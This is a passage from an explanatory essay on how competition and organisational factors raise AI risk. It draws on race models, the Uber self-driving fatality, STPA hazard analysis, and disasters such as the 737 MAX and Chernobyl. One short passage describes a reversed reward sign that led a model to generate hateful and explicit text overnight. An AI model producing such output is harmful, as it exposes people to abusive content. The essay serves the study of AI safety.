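Armstrong and colleagues also solve an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability, x. Each team then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1) or 1, whichever is smaller. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong teams, which expect to win anyway.

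Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five bitter rivals, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two mild rivals (e = 0.4), μ = 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two bitter rivals, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

### What makes the race more dangerous

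In all three cases, the risk rises with enmity and falls as capability matters more, except where it is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology largely determines μ, though funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They saw more hope of reducing enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The danger of the race depends heavily on how bad the teams think losing is compared with disaster. If they think disaster is ten times as bad, even ten teams would choose complete safety when μ = 1 and they have no information. In the model, two teams with no information race very dangerously only if they think losing is nearly as bad as disaster, or if caution holds a team back much more than lower skill does. A developer who doubts that a disaster is possible might also race, but the model excludes this case because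 every team in it knows the odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and finds that if both fear disaster enough, a lack of trust may be all that keeps them from pausing.

Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. It also increases the danger when no team knows any capability, including its own. In that case, an extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it does not make a cut in safety more likely to change the result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

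Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if μ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if μ = 6. The risk falls when μ = 6 because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still preferred mergers, because splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations and someone would have to make sure the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

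"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that information can increase the danger. The risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, is never higher than when each team knows only its own or when all capabilities are public. A team that does not know its position has to weigh a cut in safety against its average prospects, whereas one that knows a rival is just behind can see that a small cut could decide the race. Making capabilities public raises the risk when teams are closely matched but lowers it when one is far ahead.

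If teams already know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' can make the race safer or more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 0.4, public information is safer when μ is below about 1.8 and riskier above that. When teams know only their own capability, a risky win requires all of them to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows, whereas with public information it requires only that the top two be close.

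This supports secrecy less than it may seem to, because the safest case is one in which teams do not know their own capability, and a company that hides its results from rivals still knows them itself. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and so to reach agreements.

The case for secrecy also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model and find that public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win. They also find that complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

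A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt. Learning about its own progress could lead a laboratory to reduce the risk, because it might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed their current work was dangerous. The model cannot capture this, because a team learns from its capability only where it stands in the race, not how dangerous its work is.

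### How much depends on the assumptions

The scoring rule assumes that safety only slows a team down. Suppose that complete safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one. The safety level for teams without information is then μ/(kne), so a smaller penalty has the same effect as a larger μ. Halving the penalty raises the safety level from 0.5 to 1 for two bitter rivals, and from 0.2 to 0.4 for five. If a precaution takes no time, or makes the product better, teams have no competitive reason to skip it.

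*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is often hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should produce considerable safety against many types of accident. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The 2013 model's results on enmity and the number of teams should still hold for precautions that take time and that customers do not notice, which may well include most precautions against catastrophe.

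The model has no regulator. If it had one that could measure safety and enforce a minimum of 0.9, the two bitter rivals would both choose exactly 0.9. Each would then expect a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.25, so both would have a reason to support the rule, even though each would still break it if it could.

A regulator or court could instead make the team that causes a disaster pay a penalty f, measured on the scale on which the prize is worth 1. With no information about capabilities, the equilibrium becomes

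s = min(1, (f + (1 + f)μ/n) / (e + f)).

With μ = 1, a penalty as large as the prize leads two bitter rivals to choose complete safety and raises the safety level of five such rivals from 0.2 to 0.7. Customers who abandon a careless firm have the same effect as a fine. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls on the unsafe developers themselves. The 2013 model is therefore probably too pessimistic about accidents that a company and its customers survive. But nobody can collect a fine or switch suppliers after human extinction, so the original formula still applies to the worst disasters unless a regulator acts beforehand.

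The assumption of a single winner has two parts, and relaxing them has opposite effects. One part concerns the prize. If the loser also does well, enmity (e in the model) is lower and the race is safer, but the original formulas still apply. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that a pledge by every firm to give away much of an enormous profit would have this effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning.

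The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, because each team then bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness. They also show that when capabilities are public and the highest score always wins, a bitter second-placed team takes no precautions at all. This does no harm in the 2013 model, since that team never finishes its AI. In reality, companies that come second usually release their products anyway, so the model may be too optimistic on this point.

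The teams in the model also choose only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others, but no team can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint itself. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms decide over time when to stop developing. If each firm can immediately detect that the other has stopped, both will stop by the time the risk is high enough, but very slow detection can keep them racing until disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms vary their speed and finds that faster progress in safety also makes a slowdown easier to sustain.

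With this change, ignorance is not always an advantage. Knowing how capable a rival is can lead a team to cut corners, but knowing what the rival is doing can make it safe to slow down. Competitive pressure remains, at least in part. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep developing the technology regardless of what their rivals do while the risk is low compared with the profits, and even with perfect visibility they may take it further than a monopolist would.

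## 2018 to 2022: the argument is applied to AI

Armstrong and colleagues had no data on how real developers trade safety against speed. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 gave researchers a well-documented case, though it involved a self-driving car company rather than a frontier developer. Over the next few years, several writers used this crash or the older accident research to argue that the usual way of sorting AI risks leaves out many of their causes.

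### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

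| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and held back the brakes for one second |
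| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber's trainers taught the human operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

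Two separate decisions had weakened the car's emergency braking. Uber's software waited one second before braking hard because, the company told investigators, false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers had it switch off whenever their software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

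Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

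A human operator sat behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. She had completed the same route 73 times. On this trip she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.

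Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

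In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log. The remaining operator now also had to record the car's mistakes on a tablet, which one engineer compared to looking at a phone for 10 to 15% of the drive.

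Uber removed or weakened several layers of protection at different times, each for a reason that made some sense by itself, until one person's lapse was enough to kill someone. This is close to what Rasmussen described.

*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) relays a report that Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed a warning to senior managers days before Herzberg's death. Miller wrote that a car had suffered damage "nearly every other day" in February. The records Uber gave the NTSB look much less alarming. They list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting damage that these records left out, such as damage from manual driving.

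### Did competition cause it?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their main example in February 2019, nine months before the NTSB finished its report. In their account, engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

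The NTSB did not mention rivals or careers in its findings. Uber's explanation about false alarms and the account of pressure on engineers are compatible up to a point, since a car that brakes for nothing is both a technical problem and embarrassing to demonstrate. Neither is strong evidence of motive, because Uber had reason to prefer a technical explanation and the account of pressure seems to rest on press reports. Pressure to produce is easier to see in the cut from two operators to one, which Uber itself linked to running more cars. That does not show that a rival's progress caused the cut, since a company with no competitors might also want more test miles for its money.

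The crash therefore gives some support to the release claim, which is that systemic factors make it more likely that someone will build or release a dangerous model. But it is only one case, and nobody has compared Uber with a similar company under less pressure.

Writers on AI usually divided its risks into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. If the Uber crash is an accident, the obvious remedy is better vision software or more careful engineers. Those might have helped, but the engineers would still have been working for a company that gave them reasons to take risks. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

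### Two directions of cause

AI can change incentives as well as be shaped by them. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to hit back after an attack, so countries hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find those missiles, a country might fear losing them in a first strike, and in a crisis it would have a reason to escalate before that happened. The AI would have worked as intended and need not take any part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They also give more ordinary examples, such as AI that makes large companies more efficient and so favours monopoly, or that makes personal data more profitable and so erodes privacy.

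In the second direction, existing incentives change how people build and use AI, as they say happened at Uber. Military AI is another example. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents but thought the United States might still adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

The two directions can also form a loop. A military that fears its rival's faster weapons may field its own with less testing, which gives the rival the same fear.

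The first direction supports the no-fault claim, that a catastrophe is possible even if every model behaves as specified. The second supports the release claim. Neither shows that changing incentives would reduce risk more than improving models would, because that depends on whether anyone can change the incentives. Legislatures, agencies and courts can change them within a country, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle there is that regulators lack money and expertise. No authority can impose a solution between countries.

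### Why the usual incentives may fail

Markets, liability law and regulation give most industries some reason to make their products safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why these might not be enough for AI.

Markets reward safety when customers can judge how safe a product is and would suffer if it failed. Customers may not be able to judge the safety of an AI system, because even its developers often cannot predict what it will do. The harm may also fall on someone who is not a customer, such as Herzberg, who could not have influenced Uber by switching to a competitor.

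Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. This works badly when courts cannot trace an injury to a particular developer, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million, one hundredth of the expected harm.

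Regulation can set a minimum standard, provided that regulators understand the technology and keep up with it. With self-driving cars, they were far behind. When Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission if an operator sat in the car. The federal road safety agency asked developers for safety assessments, but did not require them or evaluate those it received. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62.

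When all three are weak, developers may face something like the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two careful firms got 3 each and two hasty firms got 1 each. If only one hurried, it got 4 and the careful firm got 0. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is each firm's trust that the other will take care, and the other four each correspond to one of the four payoffs in the example.

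| Condition | Change in the example | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Two careful firms get more than 3 | The public trusts and buys more AI |
| Low exposure | A careful firm with a hasty rival gets more than 0 | Its customers have long contracts |
| Low advantage | A hasty firm with a careful rival gets less than 4 | Buyers avoid a firm with a bad record |
| Shared downside | Two hasty firms get less than 1 | A disaster brings harsh rules for everyone |

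With the original numbers, trust is not enough, because a firm gains one unit more by hurrying whatever its rival does. If a bad reputation cuts the hasty firm's gain from 4 to 2, taking care becomes the better choice for a firm that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the benefit of both taking care also rises from 3 to 4, that threshold falls to a little over 33%. Modest changes in several conditions may therefore be enough for a firm with some trust in its rival to take care.

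Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could correct mistaken beliefs about one another, work together on safety research, open more of their work to oversight and reward those who meet high standards. Correcting mistaken beliefs could be the easiest, because a firm may be racing only because it wrongly believes its rivals are. The paper explains when cooperation should be possible but does not measure how close real developers are to those conditions.

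### The list of systemic factors

Hendrycks and Mazeika brought the accident research into technical AI safety more directly. They objected to requiring every piece of safety research to show how it prevents one specific failure. Accidents in complicated systems often have several causes that feed back on one another, so research that improves a contributing factor can help even if nobody can say which accident it will prevent. They then listed such factors, giving each about a sentence. The older cases and the Uber crash help show how each one works.

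They quote the view that safety culture is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future ...". It affects whether people follow the other precautions at all. Uber had a policy of testing operators for drugs before hiring them, at random, and after crashes. But the operator in the Tempe crash had never taken a test, and her supervisor, who came to the scene, did not ask for one.

Designers are more likely to include a precaution if it takes little money or time and barely reduces performance. These drawbacks correspond to the penalty for caution in the 2013 race model, where teams were more careful when the penalty was smaller. Technical researchers can reduce these drawbacks without anyone's permission by inventing new precautions.

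Monitoring can fail by producing too many warnings as well as too few. Operators who hear constant false alarms learn to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Uber's engineers were also worried about false alarms, so they made the car wait. They would have had less reason to add that delay if the detector had been more accurate. Inspection and preventive maintenance find faults before they cause harm, but a company that cuts them may notice no difference for years. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be retesting a model after each update or reading a sample of what it does for customers.

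A safety team's resources include its staff, computing power and budget for collecting data, and some companies have no such team. A small team can run fewer tests before a launch date, so it will probably find fewer problems, and managers may mistake this for evidence that the system has few problems.

A field's incentives determine whether people benefit from safety improvements that do not also make the product more capable. Engineers can point to a feature they shipped but usually not to an accident they prevented. Uber rewarded the operator in Tempe for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company judged her on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched her videos.

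Hendrycks and Mazeika use "leadership epistemics" to mean the awareness and prudence of leaders and the quality of an organisation's collective thinking. Leaders need good information to judge well, and the people who ordered the Challenger launch did not have it.

Productivity pressure comes from targets and budgets inside the organisation, and competition pressure comes from rivals. Either can lead a team to cut corners or ignore troubling signs. The distinction matters because removing rivals does not remove internal targets such as NASA's shuttle schedule.

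Social pressure and formal rules discourage carelessness, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that these measures often address failures after they happen. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg died.

They add principles of safe design, such as having several layers of defence, giving each component only the powers it needs, and separating duties so that nobody controls a system alone. Uber failed to separate duties in its management as well as in its cars, since the same person was responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe.

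Hendrycks and Mazeika's measure of reliability makes it possible to compare such factors with improvements to a model. If a system succeeds with probability p, its "nines of reliability" are

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four nines. In the earlier example of two firms, the model made a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, so its reliability was four nines. Firm A's reviewers caught 99% of errors, which added two nines, while Firm B's hurried reviewers caught half, which added only 0.3. Firm B's deadline therefore reduced its reliability by 1.7 nines, the same loss as if its model had made dangerous errors 50 times as often. The nines add up like this only if reviewers are equally good at catching every kind of error the model makes.

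Hendrycks and Mazeika sort risks into three levels, and the Uber crash involved all of them:

1. AI system risks concern whether a single system can operate safely. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian.
2. Operational risks concern whether an organisation can run the system safely. Uber used one operator and rarely checked on her.
3. Institutional and societal risks concern whether society and its main institutions handle AI prudently. Arizona reviewed no plans before the tests.

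Competition appears at two of these levels, as pressure that leads a company to undervalue safety and as an arms race between countries.

The list was well established in other industries, which is good evidence that these factors can matter. But it does not give the relative importance of the factors, and almost any accident will fit several of them. A company could not use it to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on a larger safety team or a better detector.

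### A release decision as a control problem

In Leveson's theory, accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits that keep a process safe. She and John Thomas developed a more specific tool based on this theory, a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps and adapts them to AI. The steps are easiest to follow in an invented example, in which a company is about to release a model that can write and run code.

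In the first step, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent. Here the loss is that criminals use the model to shut down hospitals' computers. The hazard is that the public has access to a model whose safeguards are too weak for its hacking ability. The boundary of the analysis includes what the company can control, such as testing, safeguards and access, but not the hospitals' own security.

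In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The chief executive sets a launch date. A release committee can approve, delay, restrict or withdraw the model, and the product team carries out its decision. The committee should receive information from the safety team, which tests the model, and from customers.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each decision, the analysts ask how it could create the hazard. STPA gives four ways:

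| Type | What the release committee might do |
|---|---|
| Fails to act | Leaves the model available after reports of serious misuse |
| Acts when it should not | Approves a model whose hacking ability its safeguards do not cover |
| Acts too early or too late | Approves before the safety team has tested the final version |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | Ends close monitoring after two quiet weeks |

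A full description includes the controller, the action, the type, the circumstances and the hazard. For the third row, it would be that the release committee gives approval too early, when the safety team has tested only an older version, and so may expose the public to a model without adequate safeguards.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why sensible people would do this. Suppose the safety team tested the model three weeks ago and passed it. The training team has since improved the model, and told the product team but not the safety team. The committee sees the word "passed" and approves, taking an old result to cover the current model, much as the operators at Three Mile Island misread the valve light.

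The committee could be missing other feedback too. If the safety team reports only the problems it found, a deadline that halves its testing time will make its report look better. Customers may complain to a support desk that has no way to pass their complaints to the committee.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. An approval could apply only to the exact version tested, safety reports could list the tests that nobody had time to run, and the support desk could be required to pass on serious complaints within a day. These requirements make it harder to release a dangerous model by mistake, though they don't make the model itself safer.

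The analysis helps less with the deadline. If the chief executive chose the launch date because of a rival, the reason lies outside the boundary of the analysis, and the company can only protect its tests from the pressure. To deal with the pressure itself, the analysts would have to draw a larger diagram with a regulator at the top, and then find a regulator with the power to act.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three real projects: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

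The unsafe control actions fell into three main kinds. The first came from malfunctions, such as a pump releasing too little insulin. The second came from bad design choices or misuse, such as a poorly set threshold on the filter that blocks harmful images. The third came from poor coordination, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements or have too little time to meet them before a deployment deadline.

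Feedback between teams was commonly missing. For example, model developers often use data that another group collected and have no way to give that group feedback. Users may also misunderstand what a system can do. Rismani and colleagues regard one problem as particular to AI: a system's abilities change through retraining, updates or wider use, and its safeguards do not keep up.

They also found that an AI system's place in the control diagram can change. The infection alarm is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm in effect controls the doctors. Someone who tested only the model would miss this change, because it comes from the hospital's policy.

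The study shows that the procedure can be used on AI and find problems outside the model. The lead researcher did the analyses, then checked the hazards against other research and with experts. This makes it harder to tell how many hazards the method misses, or whether projects that use it have fewer accidents. None of the three cases involved a catastrophic risk.

### Is "structural risk" a useful category?

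The term spread after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, and people began to disagree about what it covered. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) makes one of the strongest cases for the term ("x-risk" means existential risk). Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger objects that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the people who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that someone intended it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, Krueger argues, but many people will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit.

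Several readers disputed what the words imply. John Wentworth said that engineers often use "accident" for an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah thought Krueger had reversed the terms' implications about blame. Shah said that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

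Steven Byrnes wanted to keep distinguishing AI that does what its designers intended from AI that does something they never wanted. Newcomers often assume that talk of extinction must be about villains, so the distinction needs explaining. But Byrnes agreed that some cases are neither accident nor misuse. If two countries fought a war with advanced AI and everyone died in the crossfire, both systems might have done what their generals wanted, and neither country need have been a "bad actor". The disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since both sides of the debate accept that such cases exist.

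The more serious objection is that the category is vague. Krueger recommends the post by Clarke and Whittlestone as a primer, but they had said that claims about shares of the danger make little sense, and "the large majority" is such a claim. It could mean that better incentives would prevent most of the danger, which one could try to test. It could also mean only that incentives play some part in most of the danger, which is probably true but of little help in deciding what to do.

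One of the two authors later went further and wrote that the categories mostly add unnecessary abstraction. The author thought it enough to remember that malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them can cause things to go wrong. A comment under the post suggests using a scale from law instead, running from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accidents. Because the scale sorts events by what people knew, people can use it to assign blame without denying that incentives mattered. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, took a similar view of the Uber crash, calling it "predictable and avoidable" and not an accident.

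Defenders of the term can point to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, which is whether the risk would stay much the same if one actor behaved differently. The Uber crash shows that the answer depends on the actor. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road. But supervisors had caught 18 other operators using phones, so replacing this one would not have removed the danger. Uber itself made its cars less dangerous when it resumed testing, by using two operators per car, keeping Volvo's automatic braking on and driving no faster than 25 mph. Arizona, however, had still not changed its rules by late 2019, so any other company could test there as Uber had before the crash.

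## The historical analogies and how well they hold

The Uber crash was a single case, and the evidence that competition caused it was thin. Writers who expect haste and rivalry to make AI dangerous have therefore relied on older and better-documented disasters. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) rely on them most, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and they cite cases from industry and the Cold War in support. In their chapter on accidents, *Organizational Risks*, they use other disasters to argue that catastrophes also happen where competition is weak. Kroll and colleagues use some of the same examples to argue that organisations often know about a hazard beforehand and have reasons not to act on it.

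| Case | Who offers it | What they use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Hendrycks and colleagues; Kroll and colleagues | Business pressure can push safety work aside |
| Ford Pinto, Bhopal | Hendrycks and colleagues | Companies cut corners to compete |
| Chernobyl | *Organizational Risks*; Kroll and colleagues | Disaster can come without competition; constant haste hides hazards |
| 2008 financial crisis | Kroll and colleagues | New techniques can hide risk from the people who profit from it |
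| Nuclear arms race | Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivals may risk extinction to avoid defeat |
| Railways in 1914 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Technology that works as intended can help to cause a catastrophe |

Most of these cases bear on the release claim, that pressure makes people more likely to build or release something dangerous. The railway case concerns the no-fault claim.

### Boeing, Ford and Union Carbide

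In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011, with American Airlines about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose down in those conditions. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

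Hendrycks and colleagues blame the rivalry with Airbus and the resulting time pressure, which they say led to inadequate testing and pilot training. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing sought approval for the software by arguing to regulators that it had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version differed in important ways, such as comparing two sensors, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

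The US Federal Aviation Administration had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so many of the people checking the design worked for the company that had the deadline. A congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. That gave Boeing a financial reason to present the new software as a minor change.

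The Boeing 737 MAX is the best of the commercial analogies, because the record links a specific rival product to a hurried design, and that design to deaths. But Airbus faced the same competition, and its new aircraft had not had a fatal crash by the time regulators grounded the MAX. Airbus also had an easier job, since the A320 stands higher off the ground and has more room for large engines. Rivalry gave both companies a reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain why only one produced a dangerous aircraft.

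An AI developer could repeat Boeing's mistake with the tanker by relying on tests of an earlier model to justify releasing a new one. The analogy is weaker after release. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and found the same fault in both crashes, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Nobody can withdraw a model from use once other people have downloaded its parameters, and its failures may be much harder to recognise than a crash. But even in aviation, the MAX reached passengers despite a strong regulator and decades of practice.

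Under pressure from imported cars, Ford planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months, and it put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where a collision could start a fire. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a favourite saying of the company's president at the time, "Safety doesn't sell". The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the car's overall safety record was about average for small cars of its day, although it did worse in fires after rear collisions. If Schwartz is right, the Pinto is a poor example of one reckless company but may be a better example of structural risk, because several manufacturers had made similar compromises and buyers who avoided Ford would not have been much safer.

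At Bhopal in December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant belonging to a subsidiary of Union Carbide killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. The company had cut maintenance and staff training as profits fell. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people often consider this a result of competition. But a company that cuts spending on a failing plant faces different pressures from one that hurries to release its most promising product. Bhopal is therefore a better guide to what an AI company might do if it ran short of money than to what a well-funded one might do with a rival a few weeks behind.

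### Disasters without competition?

On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still run the cooling pumps after a power cut. They were running the reactor at very low power, where its design made it unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods moved into the core, but their graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

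*Organizational Risks* presents Chernobyl as a state-run project without the pressures of international competition, and blames a badly prepared night shift for mishandling the test. Kroll and colleagues explain that the night shift was running the test because the plant had put it off for many hours to keep supplying electricity. The Politburo had also demanded that the industry build power stations faster, and in the constant rush the industry played down hazards and design flaws. Kroll and colleagues link the delay to factories' end-of-quarter quotas, which hardly fits an accident in April, but the demand for electricity is enough to make their point.

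Their account also makes Chernobyl sound more like a no-fault accident than it was. They write that investigators found no specific component failures and no departures from procedure. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1992 that the reactor's design mattered more than the operators' mistakes, but still thought the operators had broken some rules, for example by leaving too few control rods in the core. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the control rods' graphite tips at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made sure the Chernobyl operators understood it.

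The same chapter of the overview says that when Challenger exploded there was "no urgent need to compete or outperform rivals", because the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded. But it later attributes the disaster to a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. NASA was far short of its target for flights, and Europe's Ariane rocket competed commercially with the shuttle to launch satellites.

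A third example is the release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. The chapter says the facility was not under significant competitive pressure. But the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme because it had military rivals.

So these are fairly good examples of disasters that happened without a commercial competitor, but there was still pressure. The merged AI projects that Armstrong and colleagues hoped for could also have a launch date, a budget to defend and a leader who had promised results.

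Challenger may be most useful for understanding how developers treat warnings. If a model misbehaves in tests but does no harm after release, its developer may take the same behaviour less seriously in the next model, as NASA did with its scorched O-rings. Kroll and colleagues add that letting engineers object the night before the launch was not enough, because the organisation had not agreed beforehand that such an objection would stop it. They also mention experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the group regards the role as a formality.

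The comparison has limits, though. NASA kept flying much the same booster, and engineers could have tested how a rubber ring behaved when cold. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next. They also lack a theory that predicts what a model will do. But a popular model handles so many requests that common faults show up quickly, although rare ones may not.

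*Organizational Risks* gives a small example from AI itself. While cleaning up some code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model, so training encouraged the answers it should have discouraged. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. The mistake did no great harm, and competition seems to have played no part in it.

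### The financial crisis of 2008

In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold investors rights to the repayments. Rating agencies gave many of these products their highest grade, based on assumptions that proved badly wrong when house prices fell across the United States. Investors lost confidence in the products and then in the banks that held them. Kroll and colleagues briefly mention the crisis as a case of poor risk perception, saying that new financial technology gave people both a reason to underrate risk and a way to hide it.

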